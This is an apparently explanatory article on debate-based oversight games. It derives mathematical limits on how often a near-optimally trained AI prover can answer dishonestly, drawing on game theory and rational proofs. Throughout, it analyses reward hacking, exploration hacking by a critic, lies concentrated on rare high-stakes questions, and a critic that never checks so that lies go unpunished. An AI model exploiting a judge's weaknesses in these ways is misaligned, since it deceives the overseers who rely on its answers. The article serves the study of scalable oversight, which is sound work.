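# How much dishonesty survives when AI systems are trained to near-optimal play in oversight games

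## Oversight games and what near-optimal training means

An oversight game is a training set-up in which an AI model's reward depends on the verdict of a human judge, or a model standing in for one, often after a second model has argued against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known design, debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Designers choose the rules so that honest answers earn the most reward. Near-optimal training brings a model close to the highest reward without quite reaching it, so the model can still answer some questions dishonestly.

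### Why there is a judge, and how a debate runs

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earned a high reward. If a task has an answer key, as a maths problem with a known result does, a program can compute the reward. Many tasks have no key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give as examples summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's logs, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. A person or another model has to grade the output of such tasks, and the grader may well be weaker than the model it grades. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reproduced this gap by having a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge a stronger one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, much as a developer might use last year's model to supervise this year's.

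A model trained against a single judge learns whatever earns the judge's approval, including ways to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, and it leads to behavior such as flattery, bragging and misleading claims. Debate is meant to counter it by adding a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. The first model, called the prover, gives and defends an answer, and the second is called the critic.

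*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) describes how this could work for software. The prover writes a large, complicated change to a program and claims that it is correct. The critic replies that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The prover traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, claiming that a library function does something other than what the prover says. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the production version differs from the documented one. The judge can now reach a verdict that bears on whether the change works by looking up a version number, without having to understand the whole change.

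One narrow dispute can stand in for a full review because of how the players choose it. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments and counterarguments about a question as a tree, far too large to show to a person. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both players pick their best moves, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur who can only count the final score of a game of Go still learns which of two professionals is probably stronger. In their original version, both players have the same role. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge names the winner. Kenton and colleagues use the prover-and-critic form. The judge votes eight times on each debate, the prover's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$. Apart from penalties for excess length and faulty format, either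 player can gain only at the other's expense.

Whether near-optimal play is honest depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. They ran a small test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Both players searched for their best moves with full access to the judge, so their play was near-optimal. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to declare the false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images.

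The liar therefore still won on about one image in nine, mainly because the judge could not tell some digits apart using so few pixels. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The two sources of dishonesty in an oversight game are a weak judge and imperfect play, and describing imperfect play takes some game theory.

### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

A strategy is one player's plan for every point that the game can reach. In the software example, "always attack the function with the most library calls" is part of a critic's strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several plans. A critic with time to attack only one of ten functions might choose it at random, so that the prover cannot know in advance which one it will be. A policy is the rule a model learns in training for how to behave across all questions. Language models sample their words at random,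 so their policies are usually mixed.

Write $\mu$ for the distribution from which training draws its questions, and $V(\pi_A,\pi_B;x)$ for the prover's expected reward when a prover with policy $\pi_A$ debates question $x$ against a critic with policy $\pi_B$. The prover's average reward over questions is

$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V(\pi_A,\pi_B;x)\big].$$

The critic receives $-U$, or a constant minus $U$, which makes no difference to how it should play. A pair of policies $(\pi_A^*,\pi_B^*)$ is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) when neither player can do better by changing its own policy while the other stays put. In symbols, for every alternative $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$,

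$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B^*)\;\le\;U(\pi_A^*,\pi_B^*)\;\le\;U(\pi_A^*,\pi_B).$$

An approximate equilibrium, or $\epsilon$-equilibrium, relaxes this. Either player might gain something by switching, though never more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B^*)-\epsilon\;\le\;U(\pi_A^*,\pi_B^*)\;\le\;U(\pi_A^*,\pi_B)+\epsilon.$$

It is often more convenient to look at one player at a time. The training shortfall $\alpha$ of a prover is the average reward it gives up against its best alternative, with the critic held fixed:

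$$\alpha=\max_{\pi}\,U(\pi,\pi_B)-U(\pi_A,\pi_B).$$

The critic's shortfall is defined the same way, with the roles swapped, and a pair of policies is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium exactly when both shortfalls are at most $\epsilon$. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, a prover with $\alpha=0.01$ wins one fewer debate per hundred than the best available prover would.

These definitions compare whole policies, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) stress in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They wrote the sketch, largely at the UK AI Security Institute, to show how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe. They define equilibrium as a state in which neither debater can improve its expected pay-off with a different policy. A policy can therefore play some debates badly while its average pay-off stays close to the best. They also assume that training will not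 reach an exact equilibrium, so their argument has to work with an approximate one.

$\alpha$ is hard to measure because the maximum in its definition ranges over policies that nobody has trained. When reward stops rising, a developer learns that nearby changes no longer help, but not that no better policy exists. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying well-rewarded strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A critic might, for instance, never use a type of argument that would expose the prover. One check they suggest is to freeze the prover and keep training the critic against it. If the prover's reward does not fall significantly, they take that as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. They say that robust guarantees of this kind do not exist yet.

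The theory of debate also uses two other notions of equilibrium. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, replies to it. When the prover leads, it looks for the policy that does best against the critic's best reply, and the critic's winning reply may be different for every dishonest prover. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, regard the Stackelberg condition as technically much weaker, and argue that training towards dominant strategies is more stable in practice. Both notions have approximate versions. In the $\alpha$-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium defined by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the leader and follower may each fall short of their best by up to $\alpha$.

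Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that no practical system achieves optimal play, so what matters is behaviour near the optimum, which might differ from optimal play. They hoped that both debaters would still try to be honest there, missing some arguments but not trying to mislead the judge, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument". They expected behaviour near the optimum to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much weight the judge gives to better arguments relative to exposed flaws.

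They treated whether training can find near-optimal play as a separate question. In their proposal, debaters learn by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself, but they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at the optimum. They could imagine a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to attack, forget how to expose them. One debater then returns to lying and wins for a while. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the work, also cautioned that debate was not guaranteed to arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

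### What an average hides

Training works on averages. At each step it draws a batch of questions from $\mu$, scores the model's answers, and adjusts the model so as to lower its loss, which here is simply the negative of its reward. Over many steps this pushes down

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_A)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[V(\pi_A,\pi_B;x)\big].$$

Each question counts in proportion to how often it comes up, so a bad answer to a rare question adds almost nothing to the total, whatever its consequences in the world might be.

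Suppose that the training distribution consists of 1,000,000 questions, all equally likely, each of the form "is this code change correct?". A prover answers 999,900 of them honestly and lies on the other 100. Its dishonesty rate, the share $\gamma$ of its answers that are dishonest, is

$$\gamma=\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.0001=0.01\%.$$

Suppose too that the judge is perfect and gives a reward of 1 for every honest answer and 0 for every lie. The prover then averages 0.9999, while an entirely honest prover would average 1.

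The figure of 0.01% doesn't determine which 100 questions the prover lies on. One prover might lie about 100 trivial changes scattered at random, such as a mislabelled button or a misspelt log message, while another lies about the only 100 changes that touch the code for checking passwords. Both have the same $\gamma$ and, with this judge, the same average reward, so the training signal favours neither. A third prover that lies on every question with a probability of one in ten thousand would also have the same figures, since for a random policy $\gamma$ is the average probability of a dishonest answer over all questions.

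The first two provers meet one standard of honesty and fail another. Average-case honesty means honesty on all but a small share of questions drawn from a stated distribution: $\gamma\le 0.01\%$ over $\mu$, in this case. Per-question honesty is a guarantee for each single question, however rare. In symbols, for some small $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\pi_A\text{ answers }x\text{ dishonestly}]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x.$$

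A prover that always lies about the password code violates this requirement on 100 questions, however honest it is elsewhere. Average-case honesty also depends on the distribution of questions. If a security team uses the finished model, and 1 in 100 of the team's requests comes from those 100 questions instead of 1 in 10,000, the dishonesty rate rises to 1% even though the model hasn't changed. Buhl and colleagues accept an average-case guarantee only when it is combined with further training during deployment and a low-stakes setting, where no small number of bad decisions can do serious harm.

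Debate protocols differ in whether their guarantees cover each question or only the average over questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a separate zero-sum game for every input, and training combines these games into one by averaging over $\mu$. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a guarantee only for the average, whereas Li and colleagues prove that under theirs honesty is the best policy on each question. The second result is stronger, but it describes only the incentive to be honest. Each lie about the password code lowers the prover's reward in the debate over that question but hardly changes the average, which is all that training optimizes. A policy with a small shortfall can therefore lie on a few rare questions even in a game where lying never increases its reward.

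### Wrong answers and lies

The provers in this example lied in the ordinary sense of stating what they had reason to think false. Most of the theory does not require a lie for an answer to be dishonest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if, at every equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions drawn from $\mu$ correctly, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. On this usage, a dishonest answer is any answer that the protocol counts as false. A prover that wrongly claims its code handles empty files is dishonest whether it never considered them or noted the bug in its private reasoning.

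Bounding wrong answers rather than lies is practical because the judge sees answers and arguments, and a reward based on them can penalise a false claim without settling what the model believed. It also makes the guarantees broader, since a limit on wrong answers also limits lies that leave the judge with a false answer, though not lies that happen to be true. But the bound doesn't show how many wrong answers are lies. If a model answers 1% of questions wrongly, all of those errors could be honest mistakes or all could be deliberate.

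Some work does define honesty relative to the model's own view. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) studies peer prediction, a scheme that scores several models' answers against one another. Its formal result gives each participant a personal answer $A_i^*$. A participant is honest if it reports $A_i=A_i^*$, and deceptive if it reports an altered version $\sigma(A_i^*)$. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken answer is therefore honest under this definition, but not under the one in the debate theorems. Dishonesty rates from the two kinds of theorem measure different things and cannot be compared directly. From here on, a dishonest answer means a wrong one, unless it is described as a knowing lie.

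## The basic bound linking training shortfall, judge accuracy and lying

If lying lowers a prover's reward, a prover whose average reward is close to the best available cannot lie often. How often it can lie depends on the training shortfall $\alpha$ and on the reward gap $\Delta$, the expected reward a prover loses by answering one question dishonestly instead of honestly. "Lying" here means giving any dishonest answer, knowingly or not.

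### A prover against a fixed critic

Hold the critic's policy $\pi_B$ fixed and take a single question $x$. Let $h(x)$ be the highest expected reward the prover can get on $x$ with an honest answer, and $d(x)$ the highest it can get with a dishonest one. Suppose that on every question

$$h(x)-d(x)\;\ge\;\Delta\;>\;0.$$

A random policy may lie about the same question on some occasions and not on others, so write $\ell(x)$ for the probability that the prover answers $x$ dishonestly. Its expected reward on $x$ is then at most

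$$(1-\ell(x))\,h(x)+\ell(x)\,d(x)\;\le\;h(x)-\ell(x)\,\Delta.$$

Now average over questions drawn from $\mu$. The average of $\ell(x)$ is the dishonesty rate $\gamma$, so

$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[h(x)]-\gamma\Delta.$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[h(x)]$ is the average reward of a prover that answers every question honestly and argues as well as it can. That prover is one of the alternatives over which the definition of $\alpha$ takes its maximum, so the trained prover's reward is at least $\mathbb{E}[h(x)]-\alpha$. Putting the two inequalities together gives $\gamma\Delta\le\alpha$, or

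$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

If $\alpha=0.01$ and each lie loses the prover half a win on average, the prover can lie in at most two debates per hundred. The earlier example of a million code changes fits the formula exactly, with $\Delta=1$ for a perfect judge, $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.01\%$. Most provers would lie less than the bound allows, because they also lose reward in other ways, such as by arguing badly for a true answer, and those losses count toward the same $\alpha$.

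### Where the factor of two comes from

In that derivation $\Delta$ depends on the critic. Against a critic that never finds a bug, lies about code may carry no penalty. Measuring $\Delta$ against a critic that responds as well as possible is often more useful, because $\Delta$ then depends only on the game and the judge, and a theorist can calculate it without knowing how training went. But training will not produce a critic that good, so the bound has to allow for the difference.

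Suppose an honest prover can secure an average reward of $v$ whatever the critic does, and for any prover with dishonesty rate $\gamma$, some critic holds the prover's average reward to at most $v-\gamma\Delta$. Suppose also that each trained player is within $\alpha$ of its best reply to the other.

The prover's shortfall gives a lower limit on its reward. Switching to honesty would earn it at least $v$ against the trained critic, and it is within $\alpha$ of its best alternative, so

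$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B)\;\ge\;v-\alpha.$$

The critic's shortfall gives an upper limit. The best reply would hold the prover to $v-\gamma\Delta$, and the trained critic does worse than that by at most $\alpha$, so

$$U(\pi_A,\pi_B)\;\le\;v-\gamma\Delta+\alpha.$$

Both can be true only if $v-\alpha\le v-\gamma\Delta+\alpha$, and therefore

$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{2\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

Each player contributes one $\alpha$ to the numerator. If their shortfalls differ, the numerator is the sum $\alpha_A+\alpha_B$, so even a prover that plays its best reply exactly ($\alpha_A=0$) may lie at a rate of up to $\alpha_B/\Delta$.

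The bound is exact in the following example. Let $\Delta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.01$, and let the prover lie on 4% of questions. Against an ideal critic, the prover would lose 0.5 per lie, or 0.02 per question on average. The trained critic exposes fewer lies, so the prover loses only 0.25 per lie. The prover therefore earns 0.01 less than it would by being honest against this critic, and the critic earns 0.01 less than it could. Both shortfalls are within the allowed $\alpha$. A developer who knew only the prover's shortfall and the ideal gap would compute a limit of 2%, half the true rate. The same two $\alpha$s appear in the equilibrium proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for their protocol, divided by a gap of about $1/n$ for questions $n$ bits long.

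### The judge's accuracy

Let a win score 1 and a loss 0, and suppose that the honest side of a debate wins with probability $p$, whichever side is honest. When the prover answers honestly, it is the honest side and expects a reward of $p$. When it lies, the critic is the honest side, and the prover expects $1-p$. Hence

$$\Delta=p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

The table shows the resulting limits on the dishonesty rate for a shortfall of $\alpha=0.01$. In both columns, $p$ is the honest side's win rate, with the trained critic in the third column and with a critic that responds as well as it can in the fourth.

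| Honest side wins ($p$) | Reward gap ($2p-1$) | Limit for a fixed critic, $\alpha/(2p-1)$ | Limit when both sides fall short, $2\alpha/(2p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1.1% | about 2.2% |

Improving the judge helps most when the judge is poor. Raising $p$ from 0.55 to 0.75 makes the limit on lying five times smaller, but going from 0.95 to a perfect judge only lowers it from 1.1% to 1%. With a perfect judge, the limit equals the training shortfall, so only training closer to optimal play can reduce it further. At $p=0.505$, the gap is 0.01 and the limit is 100%, so the formula no longer restricts lying. At $p=0.5$, the verdict is random, lying carries no penalty, and there is no bound. Below 0.5, the gap is negative and lying is rewarded more than honesty, so better training makes the prover less honest.

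The scale of the rewards makes no difference, provided $\alpha$ is measured on the same scale. With $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, the gap doubles to $2(2p-1)$ and the same policy's shortfall also doubles, so the ratio stays the same.

Asking the judge for several verdicts may not help. Kenton and colleagues reward the prover with the share of eight votes it wins. The expected share is the same as with one vote, so the extra votes reduce noise without widening the gap. A majority rule would widen it if the votes were independent. With $p=0.75$, the majority of nine independent verdicts is right about 95% of the time. But nine verdicts from one model on one transcript are unlikely to be independent, since a systematic error in the first will probably recur in the others.

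Using the judge's average accuracy over a set of test debates as $p$ in this formula is an easy mistake, and it can make the limit far too optimistic. Consider a judge that always sides with the prover. If the prover is honest in 95% of the test debates, this judge is right 95% of the time, and the table gives a limit of 1.1%. But the prover loses nothing by lying, because the judge accepts lies too. The condition "whichever side is honest" rules this judge out. In general, if an honest prover wins with probability $p_A$ and an honest critic with probability $p_B$, the gap is $p_A+p_B-1$. Here that is $1+0-1=0$.

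Using average accuracy can also make the limit too low when accuracy varies by question. Suppose the honest side wins 95% of debates on nine-tenths of questions and 55% on the rest. The average is 91%, and putting $p=0.91$ into the formula gives a limit of about 1.2%. But a prover that lies on every question in the weak tenth and nowhere else has a dishonesty rate of 10%, and its shortfall is only $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, exactly the amount allowed. Using the lowest accuracy on any question, 55%, is safe and gives the correct limit of 10%. If accuracy on the weak tenth were 45%, the highest-reward policy would lie there every time, and complete honesty would have a shortfall of 0.01.

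Something like this happened in Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit test. Taking the honest player's overall win rate of 88.9% as $p$ would give a limit on lying of about 1.3% for $\alpha=0.01$. But on the few digits the judge tended to confuse, a prover free to choose its answer could well score higher by naming the wrong digit.

### From a rate to a share of questions

Markov's inequality limits how far the lies behind a given dishonesty rate can concentrate on particular questions. For any threshold $t$,

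$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x)\ge t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{t}.$$

If the prover's average probability of lying is at most $\gamma$, then questions on which it lies with probability at least $t$ make up at most a fraction $\gamma/t$ of all questions. These questions add at least $t$ times their total frequency to the average, so a larger fraction would push the average above $\gamma$.

If a prover lies 1% of the time overall, then it can lie half the time or more on at most 2% of questions, and always lie on at most 1%. It can lie at least a tenth of the time on up to 10% of questions. These limits can't be tightened without knowing more about the prover's policy. For example, a prover that lies half the time on exactly 2% of questions and never on the rest has an overall rate of exactly 1%.

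Combined with the bound for two imperfect players, this implies that the share of questions on which the prover lies at least half the time is at most $4\alpha/\Delta$, which is 8% for $\alpha=0.01$ and $p=0.75$. The share is measured under the training distribution $\mu$. The inequality does not determine which questions these are, or how a policy's shortfall is distributed across questions of different difficulty.

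### Paid provers and the size of the gap

Computer scientists studied the reward gap before anyone trained debaters, in a setting where a weak computer (the judge) pays a powerful one (the prover) for answers that the judge cannot check itself. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaced the honest or malicious prover of earlier theory with a rational one that tries to maximise its expected payment. The judge pays between 0 and a fixed budget $c$, depending on the exchange. A protocol is a rational proof if the prover maximises its expected payment only by giving the right answer.

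Their main example is counting. The judge gives the prover a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and asks how many of the $2^n$ possible assignments make it true. Counting them directly is hopeless for large $n$. The judge instead picks one assignment at random and checks whether it satisfies the formula, which takes hardly any time. If the prover has reported a count of $y$, it has in effect forecast a probability of $q=y/2^n$ that the check will succeed. The judge pays according to Brier's rule, a formula that rewards accurate probability forecasts, shifted upwards so that payments are never negative. The payment works out as $4q-2q^2$ if the check succeeds and $2-2q^2$ if it fails. When the true proportion is $s$, the prover's expected payment is

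$$2(1-s)+2s^2-2(q-s)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $q=s$. So a true count always earns the most, and the judge never has to verify it.

The loss from a false count is $2(q-s)^2$, which can be tiny. With three variables and a true count of 5 out of 8, reporting 6 reduces a payment of about 1.5 by $2\times(1/8)^2\approx0.03$. With ten variables, a miscount by one reduces the payment by about 0.0000019, and each further variable divides this loss by four. A prover that maximises exactly will still count correctly, but by the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound, one with a shortfall of one millionth could miscount by one on up to about 52% of ten-variable formulas. An error of one is harmless in most counts, but it can change the answer if the question is whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula and the true count is exactly half.

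Later authors therefore asked how large a loss a protocol could guarantee. In 2014, Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald introduced the reward gap, which is the smallest loss, over all questions of a given length, that a prover suffers if it always misreports the answer. In their version for provers with limited computing power, any prover that is wrong with more than negligible probability must lose more than a negligible amount. So a prover that loses only a negligible amount is wrong with only negligible probability, which is the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound without the numbers.

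Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, call nearly the same quantity the utility gap. They worry that if the loss is small, a prover may return a default answer without doing the computation. They let a prover lose little for sending some incorrect messages along the way, as long as it loses a lot for misleading the judge about the final answer. Azar and Micali had earlier proposed penalising every deviation, which Chen and colleagues consider too strong a requirement, partly because Azar and Micali's own protocol did not meet it.

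A utility gap of $u$ means that a wrong answer reduces the provers' payment by more than $1/u$ when the judge's total budget is 1, so a small $u$ is a strong guarantee. The size of $u$ limits which problems the protocol can handle. In the 2015 work, several provers cooperate but cannot talk to each other once questioning begins, and the judge compares their answers. If $u$ is constant, the judge can settle exactly the problems that a fast (polynomial-time) computer could solve by putting a fixed number of questions, all at once, to an oracle for NEXP. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers instantly, and NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length. If $u$ may grow as a power of the input's length, the number of oracle questions may also grow with that length. If $u$ may grow exponentially, the judge can settle every problem that an exponential-time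 computer can solve by consulting an oracle for NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Two provers and three rounds of messages are enough in all three cases.

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, found an even more direct tradeoff for judges with very little memory. If the judge's memory and random bits grow only logarithmically with the question's length $n$, a one-round protocol with gap $u$ covers exactly the problems that a fast computer can solve with about $u$ simultaneous queries to an NP oracle. Making the loss from lying ten times as large therefore means roughly a tenth as many oracle queries. Judges that must also finish in logarithmic time cannot read the whole question, and the protocols for them have only polynomial gaps, in which the loss shrinks like $1/n^k$ for some constant $k$.

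The size of the gap determines how close to the optimum training must get. Suppose questions are 1,000 bits long, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prover may lie on at most 1% of questions. With a constant gap of 0.1, the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound requires a shortfall of at most 0.001. If the gap is $1/n$, the shortfall must be at most 0.00001, and measuring an average win rate to that precision takes about 2.5 billion debates. An exponential gap of $2^{-n}$ would require a shortfall of about $10^{-303}$, which makes such a protocol useless for training.

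Raising the payments does not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that a polynomial gap on a fixed budget is equivalent to a constant gap on a large enough polynomial budget. That can matter to a cloud provider, which cares about money in absolute terms. But multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies any given policy's shortfall by 1,000, so the dishonesty rate falls only if training gets closer to the optimum, measured on the original reward scale.

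Their 2018 work also shows that the utility gap and the judge's accuracy are the same kind of quantity. They convert any rational proof into one in which the judge accepts or rejects, with a probability of acceptance equal to the old expected payment. The utility gap is then the judge's chance of accepting an honest claim minus its chance of accepting a dishonest one. For the judge in the table, these chances are $p$ and $1-p$. Classical interactive proofs, which have no payments, usually require the judge to accept true claims at least two-thirds of the time and false ones at most one-third. That gap of one-third corresponds to $p=2/3$ and, for $\alpha=0.01$, to a limit of 3%.

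Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, show that no rational proof for NP can both be succinct (very short) and have a gap that shrinks no faster than some $1/n^k$. They get around this by assuming that provers have limited computing power and by using cryptography. For polynomial-time computations, the judge in their scheme runs in logarithmic time, and the prover takes only slightly longer than the computation itself. However, the number of messages grows logarithmically, while an earlier scheme needed only two.

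The laziness that worries Chen and colleagues applies to each question separately, whereas a training shortfall is an average over questions. A prover that ignores any loss below 0.01 on a single question will be honest on every question if each lie would lose it 0.1. A trained policy with an average shortfall of 0.01 can lie on a tenth of its questions, losing 0.1 each time, and lose nothing on the others.

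### What the bound assumes

The derivation needs honesty to be a best response on every question, by a margin of at least $\Delta$. Anything that lowers the reward for honest answers relative to dishonest ones reduces this margin. Chen and colleagues note that payments must cover the provers' computing costs, and training rewards have similar costs built in, such as the penalty for excess length that Kenton and colleagues use. If an honest answer needed more words than a plausible false one and lost 0.05 to such a penalty, a margin of 0.10 would fall to 0.05, and the limit at $\alpha=0.01$ would rise from 10% to 20%.

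The assumption may also fail outright on some questions. Suppose that these make up a share $\beta$ of the distribution and that the margin is at least $\Delta$ on all the others. Compare the trained prover with a second prover that copies it on the exceptional questions and is honest everywhere else. The second prover earns more by at least $\Delta$ times the rate of lies on ordinary questions, and the difference cannot exceed $\alpha$. So lies on ordinary questions make up at most $\alpha/\Delta$ of all answers, and

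$$\gamma\;\le\;\beta+\frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

If the judge favours the liar on a tenth of questions and is 95% accurate on the rest, the limit on lying is $10\%+1.1\%=11.1\%$. Further training can reduce the 1.1%, but only a better judge or better rules can reduce the 10%.

Questions that the model cannot answer also belong in $\beta$. The shortfall $\alpha$ compares a policy with the best policy training could reach, so if no reachable policy knows the answer to a question, a wrong answer to it adds nothing to $\alpha$. A prover could be at its exact optimum and still be wrong on 3% of questions because they are too hard for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that some available policy correctly answers nearly every question, along with the sub-questions a debate splits it into. Neither the judge's accuracy nor the training reward can confirm this assumption about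 the model's abilities.

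## Behaviour that approximate equilibria allow and exact ones forbid

The limit of $2\alpha/\Delta$ on lying shrinks with the training shortfall. But in some games, near-optimal play can differ from optimal play by more than a few errors, because a small tolerance for suboptimal play, or slack, can let players settle into a pattern that no exact equilibrium contains.

### Cooperation that should unravel

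The classic example from economics is *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980), which models firms that sell the same product for a fixed number of periods. Together they would profit from restricting output, but each firm does better by quietly producing more. Radner supposed that firms are satisfied with getting close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If the firms are numerous compared with the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

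The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the mechanism with simpler numbers. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Within a single round, defecting therefore earns 2 points more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 point more against a defector.

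If the same two players meet for exactly 100 rounds, they defect in every round of an exact equilibrium. If either player might cooperate in some round, there would be a last such round. In that round, the player could defect instead and gain at least 1 point without losing anything afterwards, because both players defect in all later rounds anyway. So no such round can exist.

Suppose instead that both players follow a trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Each earns $100\times3=300$. A player who breaks the pattern in round $k$ earns 3 in each of the $k-1$ rounds before it, 5 in that round and 1 in each round after it:

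$$3(k-1)+5+(100-k)=2k+102.$$

Defecting in round 100 gives 302 points, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. Defecting in round 99 also gives 300, and defecting earlier gives less. The most a player can gain by defecting is therefore 2 points over the whole game, or 0.02 per round. With a slack of 0.02 per round, full cooperation is an approximate equilibrium, and each player averages 3 points per round instead of 1. That increase of 2 points per round is a hundred times the slack that allows it.

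The slack needed for full cooperation is $2/N$ in a game of $N$ rounds, so any positive slack is enough if the game is long enough. If the length is fixed, a small enough slack rules out cooperation. Over 100 rounds, any non-random pattern other than constant defection leaves some player at least 0.01 per round below the best it could get, so a smaller slack rules out all such patterns. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) prove a general version for finite games in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. Once the slack is small enough, the only non-random strategies that are near-optimal after every possible course of play are exactly optimal ones. They point out that this does not contradict Radner, who lets the number of rounds grow as the slack shrinks.

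### A critic that never checks

The same problem appears in a much smaller oversight game. The prover either answers honestly or lies, and the critic either checks the answer or lets it pass. The prover starts with one point and loses it to the critic if the critic catches a lie. Each cell below lists the prover's reward first.

| | Critic checks | Critic does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
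| Prover lies | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The prover never lies in an exact equilibrium of this game. If it lied with any positive probability, the critic would do best to check every time, and the prover would then do better to be honest. The critic is much less constrained. Its payoff against an honest prover is zero whatever it does, so never checking is a best reply, and there is an exact equilibrium in which the prover is always honest and the critic never checks.

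With a slack of $\alpha=0.01$, the prover can lie on 1% of questions while the critic never checks. The prover earns 1 on every question, the most the game offers, so its shortfall is zero. The critic could earn 0.01 per question by checking, so its shortfall is 0.01. Both are therefore near-optimal, even though no lie is punished. A developer who estimated the dishonesty rate from the lies the critic exposed would get zero.

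For a lying rate $\ell$ and checking rate $c$, the prover's shortfall is $\ell c$ and the critic's is $\ell(1-c)$. These add up to $\ell$, so if each player is within $\alpha$ of its best, the lying rate is at most $2\alpha$, as the general bound requires. The bound does not fix the share of lies that the critic catches. At $\alpha=0.01$, the prover could lie on 2% of questions and lose half of those debates, or lie on 1% and lose none.

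Mailath and colleagues study slack for a different reason, because a model of a game may have its payoffs slightly wrong. The critic's failure to check can also be read this way. If each check lowered the critic's payoff by 0.01, a critic facing an opponent that lies 1% of the time would gain nothing by checking, so never checking would be an exact best reply. A shortfall of 0.01 in training can thus have the same effect as a small penalty for checking that the rules leave out.

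### Well-supported equilibria

The usual definition of approximate equilibrium limits only how much a player loses on average. At $\alpha=0.01$, it therefore also allows a prover to lie on 1% of questions to a critic that checks every answer, even though each lie loses the prover a whole point.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses a stricter notion, the approximately well-supported equilibrium, in which a player may give positive probability to an action only if its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best available. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, this rules out the prover who lies to a tireless critic, since lying earns 0 and honesty earns 1.

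But the never-checking critic meets this stricter condition. Against that critic, the prover earns the same by lying as by being honest. If the prover lies 1% of the time, checking earns the critic 0.01 and not checking earns 0, a difference within the tolerance. More generally, when $\epsilon$ is below 1, the prover can lie only if the critic checks at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers. The critic then lets some answers pass, which the condition allows only if the prover lies at a rate of at most $\epsilon$. The stricter condition therefore lowers the maximum lying rate from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, but it does this by removing lies that the critic would have caught, and nearly all the remaining lies go unpunished.

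Every well-supported $\epsilon$-equilibrium is also an ordinary one. For the other direction, Daskalakis and colleagues give a conversion. With two players and rewards between 0 and 1, any ordinary $\epsilon$-equilibrium yields a well-supported one with slack

$$\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big(\sqrt{\epsilon}+5\big)=\epsilon+5\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

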